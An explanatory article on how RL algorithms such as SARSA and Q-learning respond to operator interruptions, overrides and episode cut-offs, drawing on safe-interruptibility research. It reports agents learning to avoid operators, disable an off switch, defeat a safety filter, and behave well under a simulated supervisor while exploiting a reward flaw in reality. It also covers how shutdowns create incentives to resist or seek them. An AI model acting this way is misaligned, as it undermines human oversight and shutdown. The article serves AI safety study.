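# Why practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms blur the line between on-policy and off-policy learning

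## Behaviour policy, target policy and interruptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An on-policy algorithm estimates how well the agent does under the behaviour that produced the data, while an off-policy algorithm uses the data to estimate how well it would do under a different behaviour, usually the best one available. The distinction matters when people override an agent during learning, or when its behaviour changes because it is damaged or someone alters a setting. In theory, an on-policy algorithm takes these events into account, but an off-policy algorithm learns as if they hadn't happened.

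Deep reinforcement learning, which stores the agent's knowledge in a neural network, seldom uses the textbook algorithms unaltered. Practical systems may average over several possible actions, combine several recorded steps in one update, reuse or reweight old data, or limit the size of each update. Any of these changes can make an off-policy algorithm more sensitive to the behaviour policy than its label suggests, or an on-policy algorithm less so. The size of the effect depends on which policy's actions enter the update, which is easiest to see in the two classic algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning.

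### States, actions and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its location and whether it is holding a box. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier states and actions without losing anything. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

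When a task has no natural end, that sum can grow without limit, so most formulations multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes now, 0.5 if it comes one step later and 0.25 if it comes two steps later. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever then has a discounted total, or return, of $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$.

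The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a specified policy. The value depends on that policy, and on-policy and off-policy methods choose it differently. In small problems the agent can keep its estimates in a table, the Q-table, with one entry for each pair of state and action.

An agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest entry (the greedy action), it might never discover that another one is better. It usually explores with the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, picking an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes the greedy action 95% of the time, because half of the random picks are also the greedy action.

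The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the actions in the data, and the target policy is the rule whose value the algorithm is learning. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe off-policy learning as estimating the values of the target policy while the agent follows a different one. Often the target policy is greedy and the behaviour policy is more exploratory. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that separating the two lets an algorithm reuse experience more effectively.

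### The two updates

SARSA and Q-learning both use one step of experience, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. Both then move the table entry $Q(s,a)$ a small way towards a target, with the learning rate $\alpha$ setting how far.

SARSA:
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Q-learning:
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{x} Q(s',x) - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

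In the SARSA line, $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes in $s'$. In the Q-learning line, $x$ ranges over all the actions available in $s'$, and the algorithm uses the highest table entry whether or not the agent then takes that action. Both targets combine one real reward with the agent's own table estimate of the rewards that follow. Using a current estimate in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping.

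Suppose the table holds 2 for action $a$ and 1 for action $b$ in the next state, the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.5$. The Q-learning target is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, whatever the agent does next. The SARSA target is 2 if the agent next takes $a$, and 1.5 if it next takes $b$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints short programs for the two algorithms that are otherwise nearly the same. The SARSA program draws the next action by the $\varepsilon$-greedy rule, uses that action's entry in the target and then carries the action out. The Q-learning program uses the highest entry in the target and draws the next action after the update.

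Neither update depends on how the first action, $a$, was chosen. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return if the agent takes $a$ in $s$, which is the same whether the greedy rule, a random draw or someone else selected $a$. The behaviour policy can therefore affect the target of a one-step update only through the next action.

Over many updates the random variation averages out, and each algorithm settles at its fixed point, the set of values at which the average update is zero. Q-learning settles at the optimal values, which are the returns if the agent always takes the best action from the next state on. SARSA settles at the values of the behaviour policy, including its exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difference with a gridworld in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning learns the values of the edge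 route, and the agent occasionally falls off as it explores. SARSA learns a path further from the edge because its values account for these falls. SARSA also reaches the optimal values if exploration fades to zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. This condition is called GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

Sutton and Barto trace Q-learning to Watkins in 1989. They credit a rigorous proof of its convergence to Watkins and Dayan in 1992, and the convergence proof for SARSA to Singh and colleagues in 2000.

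The SARSA target treats a random exploratory step off the cliff like any other step. The agent is in effect overriding itself, and SARSA includes the resulting penalty in its value estimates. The same issue is more pronounced when an operator overrides the agent.

### Interruptions as a forced policy

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) treats interruptions formally, starting with the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, with a larger reward for carrying. It rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a human has to shut it down and bring it in. The designer's rewards are unchanged, but half the trips now end without a reward, so a robot that learns from this experience has a growing reason to stay indoors. The human intervened to protect the robot but unintentionally taught it to avoid the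 more important job.

Their remedy starts with where the interruption sits in the model. If it belonged to the environment, any competent learner would learn about it just as it learns about walls. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model it as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, so that the agent appears to have chosen the imposed actions itself. An interruption scheme has three parts: a function $I$, between 0 and 1, that marks the situations calling for an interruption; a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that the agent follows while interrupted, such as stepping back from an edge or halting; and a number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 that can change over time. What the agent actually does is then a mixture:

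$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a\mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the intended policy, which the agent would follow without interruptions, and the mixture on the left is the executed policy. In one example state, $I = 1$, $\theta = 0.6$, the interruption always imposes action $b$, and $\pi$ picks $b$ 5% of the time. The executed policy then picks $b$ with probability $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.62$.

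Orseau and Armstrong stress that $\theta$ is the chance that the agent obeys once somebody has pressed the red button, not the chance that a human presses it, so it belongs to the agent's design. Their scheme therefore makes the button fail sometimes on purpose, more often early in training than late. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the button for emergencies, but they accept it because an agent that obeys every time from the start may never find out what it would have gained otherwise. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the framework to several agents learning together, gives the same two reasons for the sequence of $\theta$ values. A cap below 1 keeps the learning on course, and growth towards 1 makes the agents eventually respond to interruptions.

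### What safe interruptibility requires

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares two futures. Let the agent learn while the operator keeps interrupting it. At any moment $t$, suppose that the interruptions stop for good and the agent follows its intended policy $\pi$ from there on. Its expected return is $V^{\pi}_t$. An agent that acted optimally from the same moment, after the same history, would expect $V^{*}_t$. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which the gap vanishes:

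$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\big] = 0$$

The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Informally, the agent should eventually act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

An agent can do well under interruption without meeting the definition. An agent that maximised the reward it actually collects would take the operator's interruptions into account when planning. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this policy, which is optimal given the interruptions, fails even the weak version of the definition. They acknowledge that training the agent to the optimum first and allowing interruptions only afterwards avoids the difficulty, but this does not help an agent that keeps learning while people supervise it.

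### A two-state example

Their proof uses a two-state world. A slightly adapted version, with discount 0.5, is small enough to solve by hand.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $a$ | 1 | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | $b$ | 0.9 | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $a$ | 1 | $s_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $b$ | 0 | $s_1$ |

An operator forces action $b$ with probability $\theta$ in $s_2$ but never interferes in $s_1$. Without interruptions, the agent does best by always taking $a$, which leads through $s_2$, earns 1 at every step and is worth 2. Staying in $s_1$ by repeating $b$ is worth slightly less, since it earns 0.9 at every step, for a value of $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$.

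Now let $w$, the interruption weight, be the probability that the learned values assign to the forced action in $s_2$. It describes the algorithm's estimates, and it need not equal the rate at which the operator really intervenes. Neither $w$ nor the threshold below comes from Orseau and Armstrong; both are own calculations from their rewards. Write $V$ for the value of going round through $s_2$, starting in $s_1$. The first step pays 1. The second, discounted by half, pays 1 with probability $1-w$ and nothing with probability $w$. Then the agent is back in $s_1$, two steps later, with $V$ ahead of it again at a quarter of its weight:

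$$V = 1 + 0.5\,(1-w) + 0.25\,V$$

Collecting the terms in $V$ gives $0.75\,V = 1.5 - 0.5\,w$, and so

$$V = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,w$$

This falls below 1.8 once $w$ exceeds 0.3. The route is worth 1.6 at $w = 0.6$ and about 1.33 at $w = 1$. The threshold is the same for an agent that considers just one trip through $s_2$ before settling in $s_1$, because that trip is worth $1.95 - 0.5\,w$.

Q-learning has $w = 0$. Its target for the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ uses the higher of the two entries for $s_2$, which at the fixed point are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Even if the operator forces $b$ on 60% of visits, Q-learning correctly updates the entry for $b$ towards 1 each time. But the entry for $a$ stays at 2, and only that entry affects the estimate for $s_1$, so the agent keeps going to $s_2$.

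SARSA has $w = \theta$ once exploration has died away, because the next action in its target is the one the executed policy took, which is $b$ in a share $\theta$ of the visits. If the operator intervenes in 20% of visits, the route through $s_2$ still looks better, at about 1.87, and the agent keeps using it. At 60%, SARSA's estimate for taking $a$ in $s_1$ settles at 1.65, against 1.8 for $b$, so the agent stays put and hardly ever meets the operator. Anyone reading the logs would see interruptions become rare and could easily take this as a sign that the agent no longer needed them.

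### The two theorems and their conditions

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, Q-learning's table converges to the optimal values, whatever policy produced the data. If exploration also fades, the intended policy becomes greedy with respect to those values and therefore optimal, so the gap in the definition goes to zero.

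*Safely Interruptible Agents* proves that SARSA fails to meet even the weak version of safe interruptibility. Under interruption, SARSA converges to its own table of values, in which the value of each next state is a mixture, with weight $\theta I$ on the interruption policy's actions and the rest on the best action. In the two-state world, when $\theta \ge 0.5$, this table values the route through $s_2$ at 1.75 at most, so the agent stays in $s_1$ with 1.8 when it could have 2. The definition requires $\theta$ to rise to 1, so it eventually passes 0.5, and the gap of 0.2 never closes. A small change to the algorithm, called Safe Sarsa, fixes this by computing the target with an action drawn from the intended policy instead of the action carried out.

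The results assume that the world has finitely many states and actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards are bounded. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number, so that the estimates can move as far as needed and still converge. Exploration must never stop, and interruptions threaten this condition because an agent under the operator's control is not exploring.

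To try a particular one of $m$ actions by exploring, the agent has to escape the interruption (probability at least $1-\theta$), decide to explore ($\varepsilon$) and draw that action ($1/m$). Orseau and Armstrong let both $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state. The product $\varepsilon(1-\theta)$ then shrinks like $1/n$, and because the series $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ diverges, the agent tries each action infinitely often. If both shrank like $1/n$, the product would shrink like $1/n^2$, the sum would be finite, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

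Convergence is slow, however. With both constants set to 1, the agent obeys 99% of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state. But by then, with two actions available, the chance of exploring a given one is only about 1 in 20,000 per visit, so any value entry that is still wrong will stay wrong for a long time. The paper's alternative schedule, which uses the logarithm of elapsed time instead of visit counts, reaches only about 93% obedience after a million steps. The theorem covers only the limit, not how quickly the agent approaches it.

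Without the cap, Q-learning's behaviour in the two-state world can depend on the table's initial values. Suppose the operator forces $b$ in $s_2$ on every visit from the start, and the table starts at zero. The agent never takes $a$ in $s_2$, so that entry stays at zero. The entry for $b$ settles at 0.9, so the estimated value of going to $s_2$ is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 1.45$, and Q-learning avoids $s_2$ as SARSA does at $w = 1$. If the table starts at 10 instead, the agent goes to $s_2$ every time, because the entry for $a$ is never updated and stays at 10. Off-policy learning can ignore how often an action appears in the data only if the action does appear.

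Deep reinforcement learning does not meet the finite-table condition, because a neural network's value estimates share parameters. The mix of states and actions in the data affects all of them, so the behaviour policy can matter even when the update target does not depend on it. Murphy notes that combining bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation can make the estimates diverge. Orseau and Armstrong extended safe interruptibility beyond finite worlds, proving the weak version in all deterministic computable environments for an idealised agent that no computer could run. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can always be made safely interruptible.

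### Self-changes, and why they call for the opposite

An interruption comes from outside the agent, while a self-change is a change in the agent's own later behaviour, such as a higher exploration rate, a damaged motor or the effect of further learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test environment for each case. In the off-switch environment, the agent's path to its goal runs through a corridor tile where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. It can disable this mechanism by taking a longer route over a button. In the whisky and gold environment, a flask of whisky worth 5 points stands on the way to gold worth 50, and drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then moves mostly at random.

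The desired behaviour is to leave the button alone and walk around the flask. In the off-switch world this means giving up reward, since pressing the button leads to the highest score. The operator has reasons for interrupting that the reward does not include (in the story, other workers are using the corridor), and an agent that counts the reward it loses to interruptions has a motive to get rid of them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention an earlier experiment in which an agent working under a learned safety filter learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter. They add a second reason for wanting indifference. A supervisor may override a car during training and be absent once the car is in use, and a policy that relies on being stopped at the edge of the road is then dangerous.

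In the whisky example, there is no operator to defer to. The agent chooses to drink, the effect lasts, and the designer loses the gold just as the agent does, so an agent that fails to connect the flask with the staggering is making a mistake. Q-learning is prone to this mistake because, as Leike and colleagues put it, off-policy algorithms "learn what is the best policy if it could be followed". After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold. Q-learning values the flask as if the agent could follow that policy, although an agent that moves at random nine times in ten will rarely manage it.

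The difficulty is that both events reach the update in the same form, as a next action that the greedy policy would not have taken. The numbers in the two-state world stay the same if we replace the operator with a worn gripper that slips in $s_2$, so that the robot does $b$ when its policy chose $a$, and the log records $b$. If the gripper slips 60% of the time, the route through $s_2$ really is worth 1.6, and a designer would want the robot to stay in $s_1$ and collect 1.8. SARSA stays in $s_1$, but Q-learning keeps visiting $s_2$, the same behaviour that made it safe when an operator was the cause.

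Langlois and Everitt prove this more generally. Algorithms that solve Q-learning's optimality equation behave as though their chosen actions were always carried out, under any kind of modification, not just interruptions. For the same reason, these algorithms do not detect or avoid self-damage. Langlois and Everitt also warn against inferring this behaviour from an algorithm's family, since one natural way of extending SARSA to modified actions ends up with the same values as Q-learning. People do not always want an agent to be indifferent to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should anticipate the shutdown and put down whatever it is carrying.

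## What the training code records when an agent is overridden or cut off

When an operator forces a robot to do $b$ although its policy chose $a$, the training program has to store one of the two actions. If the operator ends the run instead, the program has to store whether the task itself has finished. These choices, often a single line of code, can make the operator's interventions affect Q-learning as much as they usually affect SARSA, or affect SARSA as little as they usually affect Q-learning. Knowing whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is therefore not enough to predict how an override will affect it.

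### Overrides as a separate part of the model

Langlois and Everitt start from the ordinary Markov decision process and add one component, an action-selection function $P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$. It gives the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its intended policy is $\pi$. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. The executed policy, written $\dot\pi$, follows directly:

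$$\dot\pi(a\mid s) = P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$$

If nobody interferes, $\dot\pi$ and $\pi$ are the same. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions are the special case in which $P_A$ mixes the intended policy with an interruption policy. $P_A$ can also represent a safety filter. If a policy goes forward 50% of the time, left 30% and right 20%, and the filter forbids going right, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives 62.5% forward and 37.5% left. $P_A$ can also represent a worn motor, exploration noise, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on cheap hardware.

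$P_A$ takes the whole policy as input, not only the action probabilities in the current state. It can therefore describe a supervisor who lets the agent act only after checking what the agent would do in another state or examining its neural network's activations.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent might adapt to overrides. It might steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. They call an algorithm's tendency to favour such policies an adversarial state incentive. The agent might instead change its present choice so that the override doesn't trigger or does less harm, and they call a tendency to favour this an adversarial policy incentive.

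### What each algorithm solves for

In an ordinary decision process, a good policy can be defined as the one that collects the most reward, as a solution to Q-learning's optimality equation, or as one that is greedy with respect to its own values, and these definitions are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that they are no longer equivalent once the executed action can differ from the intended one.

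Evolution strategies are a form of plain reward maximisation. They try many slightly different policies, add up the reward each one collects, and move towards the better ones. The totals reflect any reward lost to overrides, so the search optimises the policy for an environment that includes overrides. This creates both adversarial incentives.

Q-learning solves the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{x} Q(s',x)$$

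$P_A$ does not appear anywhere in this equation, which is why Q-learning ignores overrides of every kind. Neither adversarial incentive arises.

SARSA belongs to the third group, which works with the values of the agent's own policy. The ordinary equation averages over the next action $a'$ that this policy would pick. Under an override, "this policy" could mean the intended or the executed one, and the textbook equation gives no guidance because the two never differ in the textbook. Langlois and Everitt therefore write down both:

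$$\text{virtual:}\quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim \pi}\, Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{empirical:}\quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim \dot\pi}\, Q(s',a')$$

### Virtual and empirical SARSA

Virtual SARSA draws the next action in its target from the intended policy, even if the agent never takes that action. Empirical SARSA uses the action the agent took. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa already sampled from the intended policy to handle interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt's Virtual SARSA covers any kind of override.

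Virtual SARSA ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt use this as evidence against Leike and colleagues, who attributed the two algorithms' different behaviour in the whisky world to on-policy versus off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt class virtual SARSA as on-policy because it samples an action from the current policy and never maximises over actions. Under an override, it could be called off-policy by the usual definition, because the data come from the executed policy while it learns about the intended one. But the label would then change whenever an operator steps in, even though the code stays the same, so it would not help much in predicting how the algorithm responds to the operator.

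Empirical SARSA only partly responds to overrides. Its target accounts for what will happen at the next step, so it has the state incentive. But when it picks the current action, it compares the table entries as if each action were certain to be carried out.

In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Langlois and Everitt gave agents a choice of three arms with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Each run lasted one step, and an override made the agent less likely to pull an arm the more probability its policy gave that arm. Q-learning and both kinds of SARSA put all their probability on the best arm, so they pulled it only about 2% of the time and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to put 65% of its probability on the worst arm and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities directly, split its probability almost evenly between the two better arms and averaged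 −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave an explanation of its behaviour to future work. Empirical SARSA, the evolution strategy and REINFORCE all learn on-policy, yet they arrived at three different policies.

### When the updates converge

Langlois and Everitt derive their convergence results from one general theorem about tables of values. The theorem covers updates whose target uses a next action drawn from a rule that settles as learning proceeds. If a table is consistent with the final rule, it is the only one, and the learned table converges to it with probability 1. The conditions on learning rates and exploration are the same as in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs.

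Substituting each algorithm's rule gives its convergence theorem. Q-learning's rule takes the highest entry, so its table converges to the optimal values of the environment without overrides. Virtual SARSA converges to the same table if its intended policy becomes greedy in the limit. Empirical SARSA converges to the values of the executed policy, but only if a consistent table exists, and sometimes none does.

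Their counterexample has a single state, three actions and a discount of 0.9. Action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. Action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends the run. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. The override replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. While the policy keeps some chance of picking action 1, action 3 is worth more than 2, because the agent collects 1 now and may still get the 2 later. The greedy policy therefore always picks action 3. But this triggers the override, which lowers the value of action 3 to $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ and makes action 1 the greedy choice again, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

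The exploration condition is again hard to meet because it applies to executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule for choosing the policy can guarantee enough exploration when actions can be overridden.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt then trained Q-learning, both versions of SARSA and an evolution strategy in the off-switch and whisky worlds, with 15 runs for each algorithm and $10^8$ training steps. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy walked around the flask but disabled the switch, so none of the four did what a designer would want in both worlds.

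The appendix gives 10 runs of $10^7$ steps, and Langlois's *MAMDP Experiments*, the page that accompanies the code, also lists 10 runs for both worlds. Langlois and Everitt also changed the environments. They shrank the whisky world from six by three cells to four by two. Random staggering does little harm on such a small grid, so they made 80% of the drunken moves go left or down, away from the gold.

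In the off-switch experiment, a learning rate that shrank with the number of visits spread the negative effect of a permanent interruption through the table extremely slowly. The experiment therefore used a fixed rate of 0.1, and individual runs of virtual SARSA fluctuated between the two strategies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a shrinking rate, but virtual SARSA's indifference to the switch was less stable in practice than in theory.

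They also built a world in which a supervisor tests the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act for real, and stops it if it exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, Q-learning and virtual SARSA exploited the flaw openly and the supervisor stopped them. Empirical SARSA kept to the simulation, where nobody would stop it. The evolution strategy behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents are preferable here because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

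### Which action goes into the log

All of the results above assume that the program records the action the agent carried out. In Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning, the program hands over a policy, observes which action the agent took, and updates the table entry for that action. Many training loops are more naturally written so that the policy proposes an action, and the program sends it to the environment and stores what it sent. If something replaces the action on the way, the log pairs an action that never happened with the reward and next state that the replacement produced.

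If the operator in the two-state world forces $b$ on 60% of visits to $s_2$ and the program logs $b$ on those visits, the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ stays at 2. If the program logs $a$ instead, that entry also includes the interrupted visits, and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.4. The agent then prefers to stay in $s_1$, which is worth 1.8, so the entry for $a$ in $s_2$ settles at $0.4 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 1.3$. Going to $s_2$ is worth $1 + 0.5 \times 1.3 = 1.65$, the same as SARSA's value in the previous section. The table lists the combinations, using the rewards of the two-state world and assuming that exploration has faded.

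| Algorithm | Action logged when the operator forces $b$ | Interruption weight $w$ | Value of $a$ in $s_1$ | Value of $b$ in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $b$ (executed) | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Virtual SARSA | $b$ (executed) | 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Empirical SARSA | $b$ (executed) | 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| Q-learning | $a$ (intended) | 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.8 |

Using the highest action value in the next state protects Q-learning from the effects of an interruption only if the lost reward is attributed to an action other than the highest-valued one. If the training code logs the action the agent intended, the lost reward lowers the highest value itself.

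Leike and colleagues ran into this with Rainbow, a deep Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to the basic method. In their off-switch world, the agent at the interruption tile proposes to go left, towards the goal, but the interruption makes it go up into a wall instead. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as theory predicts, but only because they had changed their implementation to update on the executed action, up, rather than the proposed one, left. They mention the change in two sentences of their results. The on-policy agent A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the plots understate how much the results varied between runs.

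In the whisky world, Leike and colleagues got Rainbow to learn to avoid the flask by changing only its update, from Q-learning to SARSA. At the off switch, however, the Q-learning update gave the expected behaviour only when the log contained the right action.

Langlois and Everitt treat the choice of which action to log as a design decision. If the program logs the intended action, the override becomes part of the environment for the learner, and choosing $a$ in $s_2$ sometimes gives no reward. Q-learning and virtual SARSA would then learn to avoid the whisky, because the staggering would count as a consequence of the agent's intended moves. Langlois and Everitt did not run this variant, but the result follows from their theorems. An algorithm could therefore behave well in both of their worlds if the designer decides which action to log in each.

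Suppose the operator forces $b$ on 60% of visits to $s_2$, and a worn gripper also turns $a$ into $b$ on 20% of the remaining visits. A designer would want the robot to account for the gripper and ignore the operator. Logging the executed action throughout gives $w = 0$ and values the route through $s_2$ at 2, which ignores the gripper. Logging the intended action throughout gives $w = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ and a value of about 1.55, so the robot stays in $s_1$. If the program logs $b$ when the operator steps in and $a$ when the gripper slips, then $w = 0.2$, the route is worth about 1.87, and the robot correctly uses it. This only works if the program can distinguish the two causes. An operator's command probably leaves a trace in the software, but a slipping gripper may look the same in the log as a successful grip until the reward comes in.

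Logging the intended action also has a limit in principle, because it treats the override as part of the environment's transition, which can depend only on the current state and action. A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation doesn't fit this model, because whether the supervisor stops the agent depends on what the policy would do in a different state. As the policy changes, the same action in the same state could be allowed one week and blocked the next. Algorithms that reweight data by action probabilities must log those probabilities too, and a wrong probability introduces a separate error.

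### When the operator ends the run

When an operator switches the robot off, there is no next action to log, but the program must still assign a value to what comes next. Programs commonly do this in one of two ways. They can treat the cut-off as a true end of the task and count later rewards as 0, so the target is just $r$. Or they can bootstrap from the last state, as at any other step, so the target is $r + \gamma \max_x Q(s',x)$.

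Leike and colleagues explain why a value of 0 is dangerous. Unless the agent's expected future reward is exactly zero, the agent can do better by preventing the shutdown if that reward is positive, or by causing it if that reward is negative. A robot that earns positive rewards loses them when it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid the operator. A robot that gets a reward of −1 at every step, with a discount of 0.5 and no final step, expects a total of −2. If the program records a step as the last one, the total from that step is −1, so the robot has a reason to get itself switched off.

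The two-state world puts numbers on the first case. Let the operator end the run on a share $q$ of the robot's arrivals in $s_2$, and let the program record each of these as a true end. The value $V$ of the route through $s_2$ for a Q-learning agent is then

$$V = 1 + (1-q)\,(0.5 + 0.25\,V)$$

At $q = 0.6$ this gives about 1.33, well below the 1.8 for staying in $s_1$. The agent starts to avoid $s_2$ once $q$ exceeds about 0.16, whereas the interruption weight had to exceed 0.3 before the agent gave up the route. A cut-off distorts the estimate more than a forced action does because it removes all the later rewards rather than just one.

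If the program bootstraps from $s_2$ instead, the target is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ whether or not the operator ended the run, so Q-learning is again unaffected. The two versions of the program run the same algorithm on the same experience and differ only in the stored flag. When SARSA bootstraps after a cut-off, there is no executed next action, so the program has to draw one from the intended policy, and at that step SARSA becomes virtual SARSA.

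Bootstrapping needs a sensible estimate for the last state. If the operator ends the run every time the agent reaches $s_2$, the agent never acts there, so its choice depends on the table's initial values, as it did when the operator forced $b$ on every visit.

### Time limits

Operators are not the most common reason for a run to stop early. Most training programs cut runs off after a fixed number of steps and start again, so that the agent sees a variety of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the program records these cut-offs as true ends, which they describe as a common mistake. Their correction for tasks that have no natural time limit is the bootstrapped target:

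$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the last state. They call the method partial-episode bootstrapping and say it is valid for any early ending that the environment didn't cause, which would include an operator's stop. Their experiments cover only time limits.

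In one gridworld test, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, runs last at most three steps, and the discount is 0.99. Q-learning with random actions values a cell next to the large goal at 49. For a cell one step further away, one visit in three falls on the last step of a run, which the program records as a true end. This lowers the cell's value from 47.5 to $\tfrac23(-1 + 0.99 \times 49) + \tfrac13(-1)$, or about 31.3. The agent learned to go to the nearest goal, but with bootstrapping at the time limit it learned to go to the more rewarding one.

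This error matters for the on-policy/off-policy distinction because it makes Q-learning's target depend on the behaviour policy. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that always starts in the same state. If it stays there for all $T$ steps of a run, a step from that state appears to have a $1/T$ chance of ending the run. If it always moves away at once, the chance appears to be zero. The environment therefore appears to change with the agent's behaviour, and off-policy learning does not correct this because the error is in the target itself.

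In a second gridworld, Q-learning learned from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm samples repeatedly. The agent received a reward of −1 per step, runs stopped after 200 steps, and 10% of actions were random. When the program treated the time limit as an end, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew, as earlier researchers had reported. When it bootstrapped at the time limit instead, learning was much faster, averaged over 30 random seeds, and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. Without bootstrapping, old steps went out of date because the pattern of time-outs changed as the agent improved.

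On-policy algorithms show the same sensitivity. Pardo and colleagues modified Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, to bootstrap when a run stopped without reaching a true end, and trained it on simulated robots with ten random seeds. For a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, they cut training runs off at 300 steps and evaluated the learned policies for up to a million steps. The modified version clearly outperformed standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on runs of 1,000 steps. With training runs of only 200 steps, the hopping robot learned to keep going for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another, training on 50-step runs produced a policy that kept reaching targets over 1,000 steps.

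Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a timed game. Pardo and colleagues then recommend recording the time limit as a true end and adding the remaining time to the agent's input. Without that input, two situations that look identical to the agent can have different values, and the estimate settles on an average that is wrong for both. With it, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance, even though it fell over. That policy suits a race over a fixed time but not a robot that has to keep walking.

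The robot that loses power at 2 a.m. every night is a harder case. If it had a clock and the training code recorded the shutdown as a true end, it would learn to put its box down in time. But it would also have a reason to prevent the shutdown if it ever found a way.

### What current libraries store

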